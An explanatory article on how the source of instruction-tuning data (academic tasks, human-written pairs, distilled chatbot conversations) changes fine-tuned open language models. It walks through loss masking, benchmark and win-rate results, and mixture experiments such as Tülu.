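# How the choice of instruction data changes fine-tuned open language models

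## What an instruction source is and how its effect is measured

A large language model begins as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model can contain a lot of knowledge and still be awkward to use, because it continues the text of a request instead of carrying it out. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) asked Google's base model LaMDA-PT to translate "The dog runs" into French. The model continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

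Developers usually get a base model to follow instructions through instruction tuning, which means training it further on pairs of instructions and desired responses. This costs little compared with the original training. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) tuned the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models in three hours, using less than $100 of rented computing. Research groups with an open model's weights could therefore tune it on one dataset after another. They came to different conclusions about what makes the tuning effective. Some credit a broad mix of datasets and some a careful selection of examples, while others point to who wrote the responses or to the base model itself.

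The instruction source is where a dataset's instructions came from, such as academic tasks or real users. The response author is the person or model that wrote the responses. The two often differ, as in the many datasets where people wrote the instructions and a stronger model wrote the responses. Researchers call training data with such model-written responses distilled data.

### How a model learns from a pair

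During training, the model processes the instruction and the response as one sequence, but only the response counts toward the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Practitioners call this masking the prompt.

| Part | Text | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Translate this sentence to French: "The dog runs." | 0 |
| Response | Le chien court. | 1 |

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the conventional loss for a dataset of *N* pairs in a form equivalent to this:

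$$
\mathcal{L} = -\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|}\log p_\theta\left(r_{i,j}\mid P_i,\, r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,j-1}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|R_i|}
$$

Here $P_i$ is the instruction with any accompanying input, $r_{i,j}$ is the *j*-th token of the response, $|R_i|$ is the number of tokens in that response, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to a token given everything before it. Suppose each French word is one token and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, so the loss is their average, 0.34. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which makes "Le chien court" more probable after this instruction. The loss doesn't include the instruction's own tokens, so the model learns to imitate the response author in the situations the instructions present.

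Training on multi-turn conversations also requires choosing which turns count toward the loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two common choices: count only the assistant's final turn, or count every assistant turn and mask the user's.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches masking as standard practice, though recent experiments suggest that it is not the best setting. Chatterjee and colleagues tuned five base models of one to eight billion parameters on three datasets, trying 35 combinations of weights for prompt and response tokens on each pairing of model and dataset. Masking, which weights prompt tokens at zero and response tokens at one, never gave the best average over five benchmarks. The best combination scored 6.55% higher on average, in relative terms. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the best of the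 35 combinations was chosen on the same benchmarks used to measure the gain. In more than half of the 15 pairings, the gain was under 3%.

The thesis *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports improvements in many settings from including instruction tokens in the training loss. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, this helps when prompts are long and responses are brief, or when there are few examples. One large family of datasets typically has long prompts and brief responses, so a comparison that excludes prompts from the loss for every dataset may put that family at some disadvantage.

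### The main kinds of source

FLAN-style data takes existing academic language tasks and rewrites them as instructions. Wei and colleagues collected 62 public datasets and wrote ten templates for each. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review when the original task was to judge one. A typical item gives a short biography of a German singer who won a television show despite bad reviews from the jury, asks whether one can conclude that people on television disliked him, and lists three options. The whole target response is "Yes". The later FLAN V2 adds more task collections and includes reasoning, dialogue and programming data.

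Other datasets consist of pairs that people wrote from scratch. Thousands of employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly, according to TensorFlow's description of the dataset, in categories such as brainstorming, classification and summarization. A typical item contains a Wikipedia passage, a request to summarize it and an employee's summary. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) describe how one volunteer writes an opening prompt, others write competing replies, and others continue from those replies, so that each prompt grows into a tree of possible conversations. Written guidelines asked for polite, helpful and concise answers. The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages. It is only approximately human-written, because 8,576 of the messages are synthetic and Kilcher and colleagues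 acknowledge that some volunteers may have used automated tools.

Having a model write the instructions as well as the responses is cheaper. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), a plain pretrained model generates new tasks, with inputs and outputs, and a filter removes the poor ones. The method aims for instructions such as "Write an essay about school safety." Taori and colleagues simplified the procedure to train Alpaca. They gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 175 human-written examples to follow and got 52,000 instruction-response pairs for under $500. They noticed that Alpaca's answers, like text-davinci-003's, were shorter than ChatGPT's.

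ShareGPT is a website where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. The instructions come from real users with their own purposes, and the responses come from a commercial chatbot. In a typical conversation, a user might ask how to format a résumé, get a long answer, and ask a follow-up question. LMSYS trained *Vicuna* (2023) on about 70,000 such conversations and kept the dataset private, so later researchers have used reproductions.

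Question-and-answer forums supply pairs in which people wrote both the question and the answer without a language model in mind. For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took three quarters of their 1,000 training pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. From Stack Exchange, they kept top answers with a score of at least 10 and a length between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and dropped those written in the first person, which do not sound like an assistant. One LIMA question, reprinted in *LIMIT* (2023), asks whether an algorithm is worth patenting for somebody who cannot afford to defend the patent. The answer is a full paragraph and includes the point that competitors may stay away simply because the patent exists.

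### What changes along with the source

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) made the widest early comparison of such datasets in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, putting twelve of them into one format and tuning the same base models on each. Many later experiments still refer to these datasets, though they are several years old and stronger models have long since replaced the ones that wrote their responses. Lengths in the table are averages in tokens.

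| Dataset | Where the pairs came from | Examples | Turns | Prompt length | Response length |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SuperNI | Academic tasks with human-written instructions | 96,913 | 1.0 | 291.1 | 38.7 |
| CoT | Academic tasks with human-written reasoning steps | 100,000 | 1.0 | 266.0 | 53.2 |
| FLAN V2 | Academic tasks with human-written instructions | 100,000 | 1.0 | 355.7 | 31.2 |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | 15,011 | 1.0 | 118.1 | 91.3 |
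| Open Assistant 1 | Volunteers | 34,795 | 1.6 | 34.8 | 212.5 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 without instruction tuning | 82,439 | 1.0 | 41.5 | 29.3 |
| Unnatural Instructions | Davinci-002 | 68,478 | 1.0 | 107.8 | 23.6 |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 52,002 | 1.0 | 27.8 | 64.6 |
| Code-Alpaca | Davinci-003, programming tasks | 20,022 | 1.0 | 35.6 | 67.8 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | Alpaca's instructions, responses by GPT-4 | 52,002 | 1.0 | 28.0 | 161.8 |
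| Baize | ChatGPT in conversation with itself | 210,311 | 3.1 | 17.6 | 52.8 |
| ShareGPT | Users' prompts, responses by various chatbots | 168,864 | 3.2 | 71.0 | 357.8 |

If a model tuned on ShareGPT chats better than one tuned on FLAN V2, any of several differences between the datasets could be the reason. Researchers wrote the instructions in FLAN V2, and the responses are mostly labels and short answers from old benchmarks. In ShareGPT, users wrote the instructions and chatbots replied. The datasets also cover different ranges of tasks. Prompts are five times as long in FLAN V2, and responses are eleven times as long in ShareGPT. ShareGPT also has two thirds more examples, and it is the only one of the two with several turns.

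The loss gives every response token the same weight, so in a mixture of the two datasets an average ShareGPT response influences the model about as much as eleven FLAN V2 responses. Multiplying the number of examples by average response length gives about 3 million response tokens for FLAN V2 and at least 60 million for ShareGPT. Wang and colleagues cut FLAN V2 and CoT to 100,000 examples to bring dataset sizes closer together, but Dolly stayed at 15,000. Since every model made two passes over its data, the amount of training also differed widely between models.

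Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca are a closer pair. They share the same instructions and number of examples, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of which model wrote the responses. But the average response is 65 tokens in Alpaca and 162 in GPT4-Alpaca, so we can't tell from these two datasets alone whether GPT-4's answers help because they are better or because they are longer. Zhou and colleagues had the same problem when they tested prompt diversity. They compared 2,000 pairs from Stack Exchange with 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question, and acknowledged that the two sources may differ in other ways. In their 1,000-pair set, the wikiHow responses average 1,811 tokens and the Stack Exchange responses about 525.

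*An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data* also lists quality filtering, subject area and language among the ways instruction sources differ. OpenAssistant, for example, is less than half English, so choosing it over Dolly changes both the language of the training data and who wrote it.

Researchers can narrow down the possible causes of a difference in two ways. A matched comparison holds dataset size, base model and training settings equal. An ablation changes or removes a single ingredient of one dataset and measures the difference. A matched comparison still mixes the effects of response author, length and task range unless the experimenter deliberately separates them, so a small ablation can be better evidence about causes than a large table of scores.

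### Benchmarks with fixed answers

The effect of a source on a benchmark is the tuned model's score minus the score of either the untuned base model or the same base model tuned on something else. Five benchmarks recur, and the set-ups below are those of Wang and colleagues' main comparison. "Examples shown" means solved problems that the experimenter puts in the prompt before the test problem.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Set-up and score |
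|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level | No examples shown; % correct |
| GSM | Solve grade-school mathematics problems in words | 8 examples shown, with reasoning; % correct on 200 problems |
| BBH | Solve 23 kinds of hard reasoning task from the larger collection BIG-Bench | 3 examples shown, with reasoning; % correct |
| TyDiQA | Answer questions in 11 languages from a passage that contains the answer | 1 example shown; word overlap with the reference answer (F1) |
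| HumanEval | Complete 164 Python functions from their descriptions | No examples shown; estimated % of problems that at least one of ten attempts solves |

Wang and colleagues call HumanEval "Codex-Eval" to avoid confusion with their tests that use human raters. To save time, they sampled only 200 of the 1,319 problems in the GSM test. At a score of 20%, this gives a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between datasets is weak evidence that one is better.

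### Win rates and safety tests

Open requests such as "write me a cover letter" have no answer key, and here researchers compare responses instead. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, define the win rate as the percentage of times a judge prefers the tested model's output to that of a fixed reference model. Over *n* prompts, with $y_i$ the tested model's response and $y_i^{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's:

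$$
\text{win rate} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{the judge prefers } y_i \text{ to } y_i^{\text{ref}}\,\right]
$$

The bracket equals 1 when the judge prefers the tested model and 0 otherwise. Ignoring ties, 50% means the judge prefers each model equally often.

AlpacaEval is the most common test of this type in the early comparisons. Dubois and colleagues took its 805 prompts from five existing collections: 252 from the Self-Instruct test set, 188 from OpenAssistant's, 129 from a helpfulness test by the AI company Anthropic, 80 from Vicuna and 156 from Koala, another research chatbot. They had a log of what real users typed into the public Alpaca demo but could not release it for privacy reasons, so they combined public sets until systems ranked much the same on the mixture as on the private log. The prompts range from a question about the causes of the Great Depression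 to a request to turn a Martin Luther King speech into a rap song.

More than half of the evaluation prompts, 440, come from the test sets of Self-Instruct and OpenAssistant, whose training data are among the sources being compared. This may favour models tuned on similar prompts. GPT-4, the usual judge, also helped write the 80 Vicuna questions.

Wang and colleagues use Davinci-003 as the reference model and show the judge the two responses in random order. An AI judge is cheap and agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other (65% against 66% in Dubois and colleagues' measurements), but it has biases, notably toward longer answers. A win rate depends on both the judge and the reference model. Chatterjee and colleagues kept the prompts and the reference but used a smaller judge, GPT-4o-mini, so their figures are not comparable with those of 2023. Wang and colleagues also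 left the untuned LLaMA models out of AlpacaEval because these follow instructions too poorly without special prompting, so there is no baseline win rate to subtract from those of the tuned models.

The experimenters used two safety tests. For ToxiGen, which measures hateful language, they give the model prompts that invite abuse of particular social groups, 500 per group, and use a smaller language model as a classifier to label toxic continuations. The score is the percentage of outputs that are toxic, so lower is better, and a model that refuses every prompt scores zero, the best possible score. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Two other classifiers label whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. The main score is the percentage of answers that are both, because a model could otherwise score well by declining to answer.

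## The view that each source teaches different skills and sources should be combined

On this view, instruction tuning mostly improves the skills used in the training examples. Worked arithmetic makes a model better at arithmetic and shared chats make it better at conversation, but no single source covers everything people want from an assistant. Developers should therefore combine sources and accept that the resulting model may not be the best at any one task. This is good advice only if sources differ in which abilities they improve and a mixture keeps most of the separate gains.

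### The Flan Collection

The idea predates most open chat assistants. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned T5-XL, a three-billion-parameter model, separately on FLAN V2 and on three of the older collections it includes. FLAN V2 has 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. With no examples in the prompt, the model tuned on FLAN V2 scored 50.3% on MMLU. The best of the other three, tuned on P3++, scored 46.1%, and the one tuned on SuperNI scored 35.6%.

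To find out what each source contributed, they started from an equally weighted mixture and removed one source at a time. "Familiar tasks" in the table are eight tasks that also occur in the full training collection. T0-SF is the part of P3++ that does not overlap with the original 2021 FLAN data.

| Training mixture | Familiar tasks | Step-by-step reasoning | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All sources, equal weights | 64.9 | 41.4 | 47.3 |
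| Without Flan 2021 | 55.3 | 38.6 | 45.7 |
| Without T0-SF | 63.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 |
| Without SuperNI | 65.9 | 42.2 | 46.8 |
| Without chain-of-thought data | 65.6 | 29.1 | 46.8 |
| Without programming data | 66.9 | 42.3 | 46.8 |
| Without dialogue data | 65.4 | 40.3 | 47.1 |
| All sources, adjusted weights | 66.4 | 40.1 | 48.1 |

In chain-of-thought data, each response gives the reasoning before the answer. Removing this data lowered scores on the reasoning tests by 12 points and barely changed other scores, as one would expect if this source taught a separate skill. Each of the six removals lowered the MMLU score, though one lowered it by only 0.2 points. Three of them slightly raised the reasoning score, so the sources also interfere with each other a little.

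Training on more tasks seemed to help models with unfamiliar ones. Longpre and colleagues tuned T5 models of five sizes on random subsets of tasks, from 8 up to the full set. MMLU scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of tasks doubled, and every model except the smallest did best with the full set. Scores on familiar tasks, however, peaked at around 200 tasks. Varying the prompt format also helped. Removing training prompts that contained solved examples lowered MMLU scores from 52.4% to 38.7% when the test supplied such examples, and from 50.3% to 47.3% when it did not.

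These tests all have fixed answers, so they don't measure chat ability. Longpre and colleagues expected newer kinds of data, such as model-written instructions for creative and dialogue tasks, to complement academic tasks, but they did not test this.

### Twelve datasets on one base model

Wang and colleagues did include chat data. They tuned LLaMA 13B on each of the twelve datasets listed in the previous section, using the same training settings. They also built two mixtures by joining datasets without adjusting the proportions. The human mixture contains FLAN V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant 1. They left out SuperNI because FLAN V2 already includes most of its tasks. The human+GPT mixture adds GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT. They named the LLaMA models tuned on this larger mixture Tülu, after a hybrid camel.

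The mean in the table covers the five benchmarks with fixed answers and leaves out AlpacaEval, for which the untuned model has no score. All columns except the last are for the 13B model.

| Training data | MMLU | GSM | BBH | TyDiQA | HumanEval | Mean of five | AlpacaEval (13B) | AlpacaEval (7B) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (untuned) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | 33.6 | – | – |
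| SuperNI | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 24.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| CoT | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 39.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| FLAN V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 35.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Dolly | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 33.9 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Open Assistant 1 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 32.6 | 58.1 | 51.4 |
| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 25.2 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
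| Unnatural Instructions | 46.4 | 8.0 | 33.7 | 40.9 | 23.9 | 30.6 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 21.9 | 21.4 |
| Code-Alpaca | 42.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 32.9 | 15.8 | 15.3 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 32.5 | 63.1 | 57.3 |
| Baize | 43.7 | 10.0 | 38.7 | 33.6 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 21.9 | 20.0 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 70.5 | 62.4 |
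| Human mixture | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 40.1 | 35.0 | 28.7 |
| Human+GPT mixture | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 42.9 | 56.5 | 48.6 |

The datasets improve different skills. CoT raises GSM from 14.5% to 40.0%, far more than any other single dataset, but it lowers HumanEval, and its model wins only 6% of its chat comparisons. ShareGPT gives the best chat model and also raises MMLU, GSM and HumanEval, but it lowers TyDiQA from 43.2 to 30.5. FLAN V2 has the highest MMLU score but one of the lowest chat win rates. Coding is a weaker example than Wang and colleagues suggest. GPT4-Alpaca, a general dataset, scored slightly higher than Code-Alpaca, the dataset they single out as helpful for coding, and ShareGPT scored about the same as Code-Alpaca.

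Some of these gains come with losses on other benchmarks, and only four of the datasets raise the mean score. CoT raises it from 33.6 for the untuned model to (44.2 + 40.0 + 41.9 + 47.8 + 23.7) / 5 = 39.5, and ShareGPT, FLAN V2 and Dolly also raise it. The other eight datasets lower it, including Open Assistant 1 and GPT4-Alpaca, the two best chat datasets after ShareGPT. Their shortfall of about one point could be chance, but the changes on individual benchmarks are large. GPT4-Alpaca gains 8 points on HumanEval and loses almost 20 on TyDiQA.

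The human+GPT mixture has a mean of 42.9, higher than any single dataset. It matches CoT in mathematics, comes close to the best coding score, and scores above the untuned model on TyDiQA, where ShareGPT alone does so badly. Wang and colleagues' published averages include AlpacaEval as a sixth test, which puts ShareGPT (42.0) well ahead of CoT (33.9) and reverses their order in the table. The mixture leads on either average. Suppose AlpacaEval gets a weight *w* and the mean of the other five gets the rest. ShareGPT then overtakes the mixture only when

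$$
70.5\,w + 36.3\,(1-w) > 56.5\,w + 42.9\,(1-w),
$$

that is, when *w* is above roughly 0.32. Someone who cares mainly about chat as GPT-4 judges it should use ShareGPT alone. Anyone with broader needs is better off with the mixture, at least on this base model. With LLaMA 65B, the mixture's lead over the untuned model on the five-benchmark mean shrinks from 9 points to under 2.

Mixing seems to work differently for benchmarks and for chat. On GSM, the mixture keeps the full benefit of its best dataset. On AlpacaEval, it scores between its component datasets, at 56.5% compared with 70.5% for ShareGPT alone. The human mixture scores 35.0%, compared with 58.1% for Open Assistant alone. This is likely because school mathematics problems are easy to recognise, so a model can learn a separate way of answering them, whereas an open request could call for either a terse FLAN-style answer or a long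 conversational one. The judge's preference for long responses probably exaggerates the loss in chat quality.

The proportions in the mixture also support this view. ShareGPT supplies 60 million of the mixture's roughly 87 million response tokens, and CoT only 5 million. CoT is thus about 6% of what the model learned to imitate, or less if every turn of the conversations is counted. Even so, the mixture scores 40.5% on GSM, compared with 27.0% for ShareGPT alone.

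### Skills and answer formats

Wang and colleagues attribute many of the losses to forgetting. Most of the datasets contain little step-by-step reasoning and little text in languages other than English, so training on them may weaken abilities the base model had.

The TyDiQA results fit this explanation poorly. Training on OpenAssistant lowers the score by ten points, even though its conversations are multilingual. The four datasets that raise the score are SuperNI, CoT, FLAN V2 and Dolly, which have the longest prompts of the twelve. Many of their items supply a passage and ask for a short answer, as TyDiQA does. TyDiQA's scoring also penalizes superfluous words. If the reference answer has two words and the model includes both in a ten-word sentence, precision is 0.2 and recall is 1, so the F1 score is only 0.33. Some of the drop after training on ShareGPT may therefore come from wordier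 answers rather than weaker multilingual ability.

Wang and colleagues found further evidence by running tests in two versions, one where the solved examples in the prompt included reasoning and one where they contained only the final answers.

| Model | GSM, reasoning shown | GSM, answers only | BBH, reasoning shown | BBH, answers only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA 13B, untuned | 14.5 | 7.0 | 39.3 | 37.1 |
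| LLaMA 13B, CoT | 40.0 | 12.5 | 41.9 | 38.7 |
| LLaMA 13B, ShareGPT | 27.0 | 6.0 | 40.4 | 23.1 |
| LLaMA 13B, human+GPT mixture | 40.5 | 4.5 | 43.3 | 40.7 |
| LLaMA 7B, untuned | 10.0 | 5.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| LLaMA 7B, SuperNI | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 37.4 |

When the examples in the prompt included reasoning, tuning on CoT raised the GSM score by 25.5 points. Without reasoning, the gain was only 5.5 points, and the model tuned on the mixture scored below the untuned model. CoT had mostly taught the model to do arithmetic in writing. This is more than a change of format, because the untuned model was given the same worked examples and solved only 14.5% of the problems. Format had a clearer effect on BBH. The 7B model tuned on SuperNI, whose responses are very short, got 37.4% of BBH questions right when answering directly but only 3.3% when the prompt called for reasoning. The model tuned on ShareGPT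 showed the opposite pattern, losing 14 points on direct answers while holding steady on reasoned ones.

So a single benchmark score can make a dataset seem to have created or destroyed an ability when it has instead changed how the model answers. This weakens the claim that sources teach separate skills, but it gives another reason to combine them. The mixture contains both short and reasoned answers, and the model trained on it beat the untuned model on both versions of BBH.

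Sources also differ in how steady they make a model's answers when a question is reworded. Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, compared untuned LLaMA 7B with ten versions of it, each tuned on a different one of the twelve datasets above. They gave each model MMLU questions under three differently worded instructions. The gap in score between the best and worst wording was 1.6 points for the untuned model and 0.2 to 1.1 points for the tuned ones.

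The dataset made more difference on other measures. After further training on classification tasks, the FLAN V2 model gave the same answer to paraphrased inputs 89.4% of the time, against 84.7% for the untuned model and 85.6% for ShareGPT. Fierro and colleagues also compared the distance between sentences with the same meaning to the distance between sentences with different meanings in the models' internal representations. SuperNI widened the gap between these distances most. ShareGPT fell below the untuned model on one of the three sets of sentences (0.108 against 0.140), although the paper says every tuned model improved on all three. FLAN-style datasets deliberately phrase the same task in many ways, which may be why they do well here. AlpacaEval would not measure this benefit, since each question appears only once.

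Fierro and colleagues found another pattern when they tested consistency in factual recall by asking for the same fact in several phrasings. The untuned model gave consistent answers 81.9% of the time. Tuning on Unnatural Instructions produced the highest figure, 84.8%, and tuning on Open Assistant the lowest, 80.5%. FLAN V2 and CoT made no real difference, so even robustness to rewording is not a single skill that one type of source supplies.

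### Whether variety or amount does the work

The datasets in the Tülu comparison differ in size, so some models got much more training than others. The human+GPT mixture has about 491,000 examples, nearly five times as many as CoT. Its advantage could come partly from more training rather than greater variety.

The GSM scores add some uncertainty of their own, because they rest on 200 problems. For a score *p*, written as a fraction, the standard error is

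$$
\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{200}},
$$

which is 2.5 points at 14.5% and 3.5 points at 40%. If we treat the two scores as independent, the difference between the untuned model and CoT has a standard error of about 4.3 points. The gain of 25.5 points is six times that, so chance cannot explain it. ShareGPT's gain of 12.5 points is about three standard errors. Dolly's gain of 3.5 points amounts to seven problems and is less than one standard error. The mixture's half-point lead over CoT is a single problem.

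Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of dataset size in *QLoRA*, which introduces a fine-tuning method that uses less memory by compressing the base model to four bits per weight and training only a small set of added weights. They cut three large datasets to 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 examples and trained for one, two or three passes. Tripling the number of examples raised MMLU scores by 0.7 points on average, while replacing Chip2, a mixed dataset with code, safety and reasoning examples, with FLAN V2 raised them by almost 10. Individual runs were noisy. For example, with 100,000 examples from Unnatural Instructions, the score fell from 41.2 after two passes to 37.0 after three. The difference between the two effects is still large, but it was measured only on MMLU and only with datasets that were already big.

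Dettmers and colleagues also compared FLAN V2 with 9,209 conversations made from the best-ranked replies in OpenAssistant. Each MMLU prompt included five solved examples. For the chat score, GPT-4 rated each model's answers to the 80 Vicuna questions, and the table gives the rating as a percentage of ChatGPT's.

| LLaMA size | MMLU, untuned | MMLU, FLAN V2 | MMLU, OpenAssistant | Chat, FLAN V2 | Chat, OpenAssistant |
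|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7B | 35.1 | 44.5 | 36.6 | 44.8 | 87.0 |
| 13B | 46.9 | 51.4 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 90.4 |
| 33B | 57.8 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 38.0 | 97.8 |
| 65B | 63.4 | 63.9 | 62.2 | 48.4 | 99.3 |

At every model size, training on FLAN V2 gave better MMLU scores and training on OpenAssistant gave far better chat scores. The chat gaps are 40 points or more, while the 95% confidence intervals extend about 5 points either way. The FLAN V2 models had also processed roughly five times as many examples, so their poor chat scores did not come from a shortage of data. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the source, because Dettmers and colleagues cut FLAN V2 responses off at 128 tokens, allowed OpenAssistant conversations 512, and included the users' messages in the loss only for OpenAssistant. Their result supports the claim that sources have different effects, but it does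 not by itself support combining them, since they trained their best chatbot on the OpenAssistant conversations alone.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a more balanced test of mixing in *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. They drew 20,000 examples each from Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and P3, a collection of academic tasks in the FLAN style, and tuned LLaMA-2 on every combination. They measured academic performance by the average score on six benchmarks and coding by HumanEval, again with ten attempts per problem. For chat, GPT-4 rated eight qualities, such as correctness and readability, on a scale up to 100.

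| Training data | Academic, 7B | Academic, 13B | HumanEval, 7B | HumanEval, 13B | Chat, 7B | Chat, 13B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 54.6 | 58.8 | 21.3 | 26.2 | – | – |
| Alpaca | 56.9 | 61.0 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| Code-Alpaca | 56.2 | 60.7 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 57.4 | 62.4 |
| P3 | 58.2 | 61.1 | 7.9 | 1.8 | 45.8 | 47.8 |
| Alpaca + Code-Alpaca | 56.1 | 59.5 | 25.0 | 27.4 | 61.2 | 65.6 |
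| Alpaca + P3 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 17.7 | 14.6 | 58.2 | 61.0 |
| Code-Alpaca + P3 | 57.9 | 61.9 | 20.1 | 25.0 | 54.2 | 58.2 |
| All three | 57.1 | 61.0 | 23.8 | 32.9 | 59.6 | 61.4 |

Fine-tuning on P3 alone cut the 13B model's score on completing programs from 26.2% to 1.8%. Adding Code-Alpaca brought it back to 25.0% and preserved the academic score. This directly shows that a second source can restore a skill lost by training on the first alone.

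Mixing all the sources worked less well for chat. Alpaca with Code-Alpaca gave the 7B and 13B models their best chat scores, and adding P3 lowered those scores by 1.6 and 4.2 points respectively. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that academic tasks interfere with chat, which is consistent with the dilution in the Tülu mixtures. Developers who want a chat assistant therefore have a reason to leave out academic data or keep its share small.

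The combinations in this experiment contain 40,000 or 60,000 examples in total, more than the single datasets. Wang, Li and colleagues tested the effect of size separately by varying how many examples they took from each source. Both academic and coding scores levelled off above 10,000, so extra data is unlikely to explain the recovery in scores.

*Rescuing Your Pruning* (2026) controls for the amount of data when testing what each source contributes. The experiment uses a model that processes images and text, and trains it to restore performance after the developers discard 90% of the image tokens. For every group of sources they removed from the training mixture, the researchers also trained a model with the same number of examples removed at random. Each targeted removal damaged the relevant ability more than the random one did. The clearest case was text-rich data, whose removal hurt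 document reading. The researchers also removed four sources that share their origin with the test sets, and concluded that this overlap did not account for the gains. The setting is quite different from tuning a base model to chat, but the text experiments of 2023 lacked this random control.

### Later mixtures

The Tülu team at the Allen Institute for AI kept combining sources but became more selective. For Tülu 2, described in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), they added newer distilled datasets and reduced the share of older ones such as FLAN. In a blog post of the same title, Ivison (2023) writes that the new mixture has 100,000 fewer examples and performs significantly better. The team wanted to save computing and was also influenced by LIMA and LIMIT, which had reported good results from small training sets. Ivison expected closer curation to shrink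 the mixture further. The new models also use LLaMA-2, which brought a large improvement of its own, so the overall gain from Tülu to Tülu 2 does not measure the effect of the data alone.

The instruction mixture of *Tulu 3* (2024) is larger still, at about 940,000 pairs. Its developers built it around a list of skills. They first selected varied requests from real users and specialised material, such as mathematics, from existing datasets, then had GPT-4o write prompts to fill gaps in instruction following, mathematics, coding and safety.

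*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compared this mixture with two other large datasets, Orca-AgentInstruct and SmolTalk, using the same training settings for each. SmolTalk has about 1.1 million examples and was designed for small conversational models. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and HumanEval here allows one attempt per problem.

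| Benchmark | Untuned | Tülu 3 mixture | SmolTalk | Orca | TuluTalk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 65.0 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 62.6 | 63.9 |
| BBH | 46.5 | 39.1 | 45.5 | 45.7 | 43.5 |
| GSM8K | 50.6 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 60.6 | 74.8 |
| HumanEval | 34.8 | 58.5 | 54.5 | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| IFEval | 12.5 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 57.7 | 74.8 |
| Mean of 14 benchmarks | 41.7 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 47.7 | 51.6 |

The Tülu 3 mixture and SmolTalk differ considerably in composition. Mathematics makes up 36% of the Tülu 3 mixture and 23% of SmolTalk. Single exchanges make up 95% of the Tülu 3 mixture, while 70% of SmolTalk consists of longer conversations. Yet the models trained on them differ by only one point on average and score almost equally in mathematics and instruction following. Models trained on the twelve datasets of 2023 differed by up to 15 points on their five-benchmark mean. The comparison is loose because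 base models and tests have changed since, but it suggests that the exact composition matters less once a mixture covers all the main skills. Broad coverage still does not prevent every loss, as all the mixtures lowered MMLU scores and the Tülu 3 mixture lowered the BBH score by 7 points.

TuluTalk, in the last column, is Djuhera and colleagues' selection from the Tülu 3 mixture and SmolTalk. They used a language model to label every example by task and quality, then kept 808,000, mostly the best-rated. TuluTalk scores only 0.2 points higher than SmolTalk but uses 27% less data.

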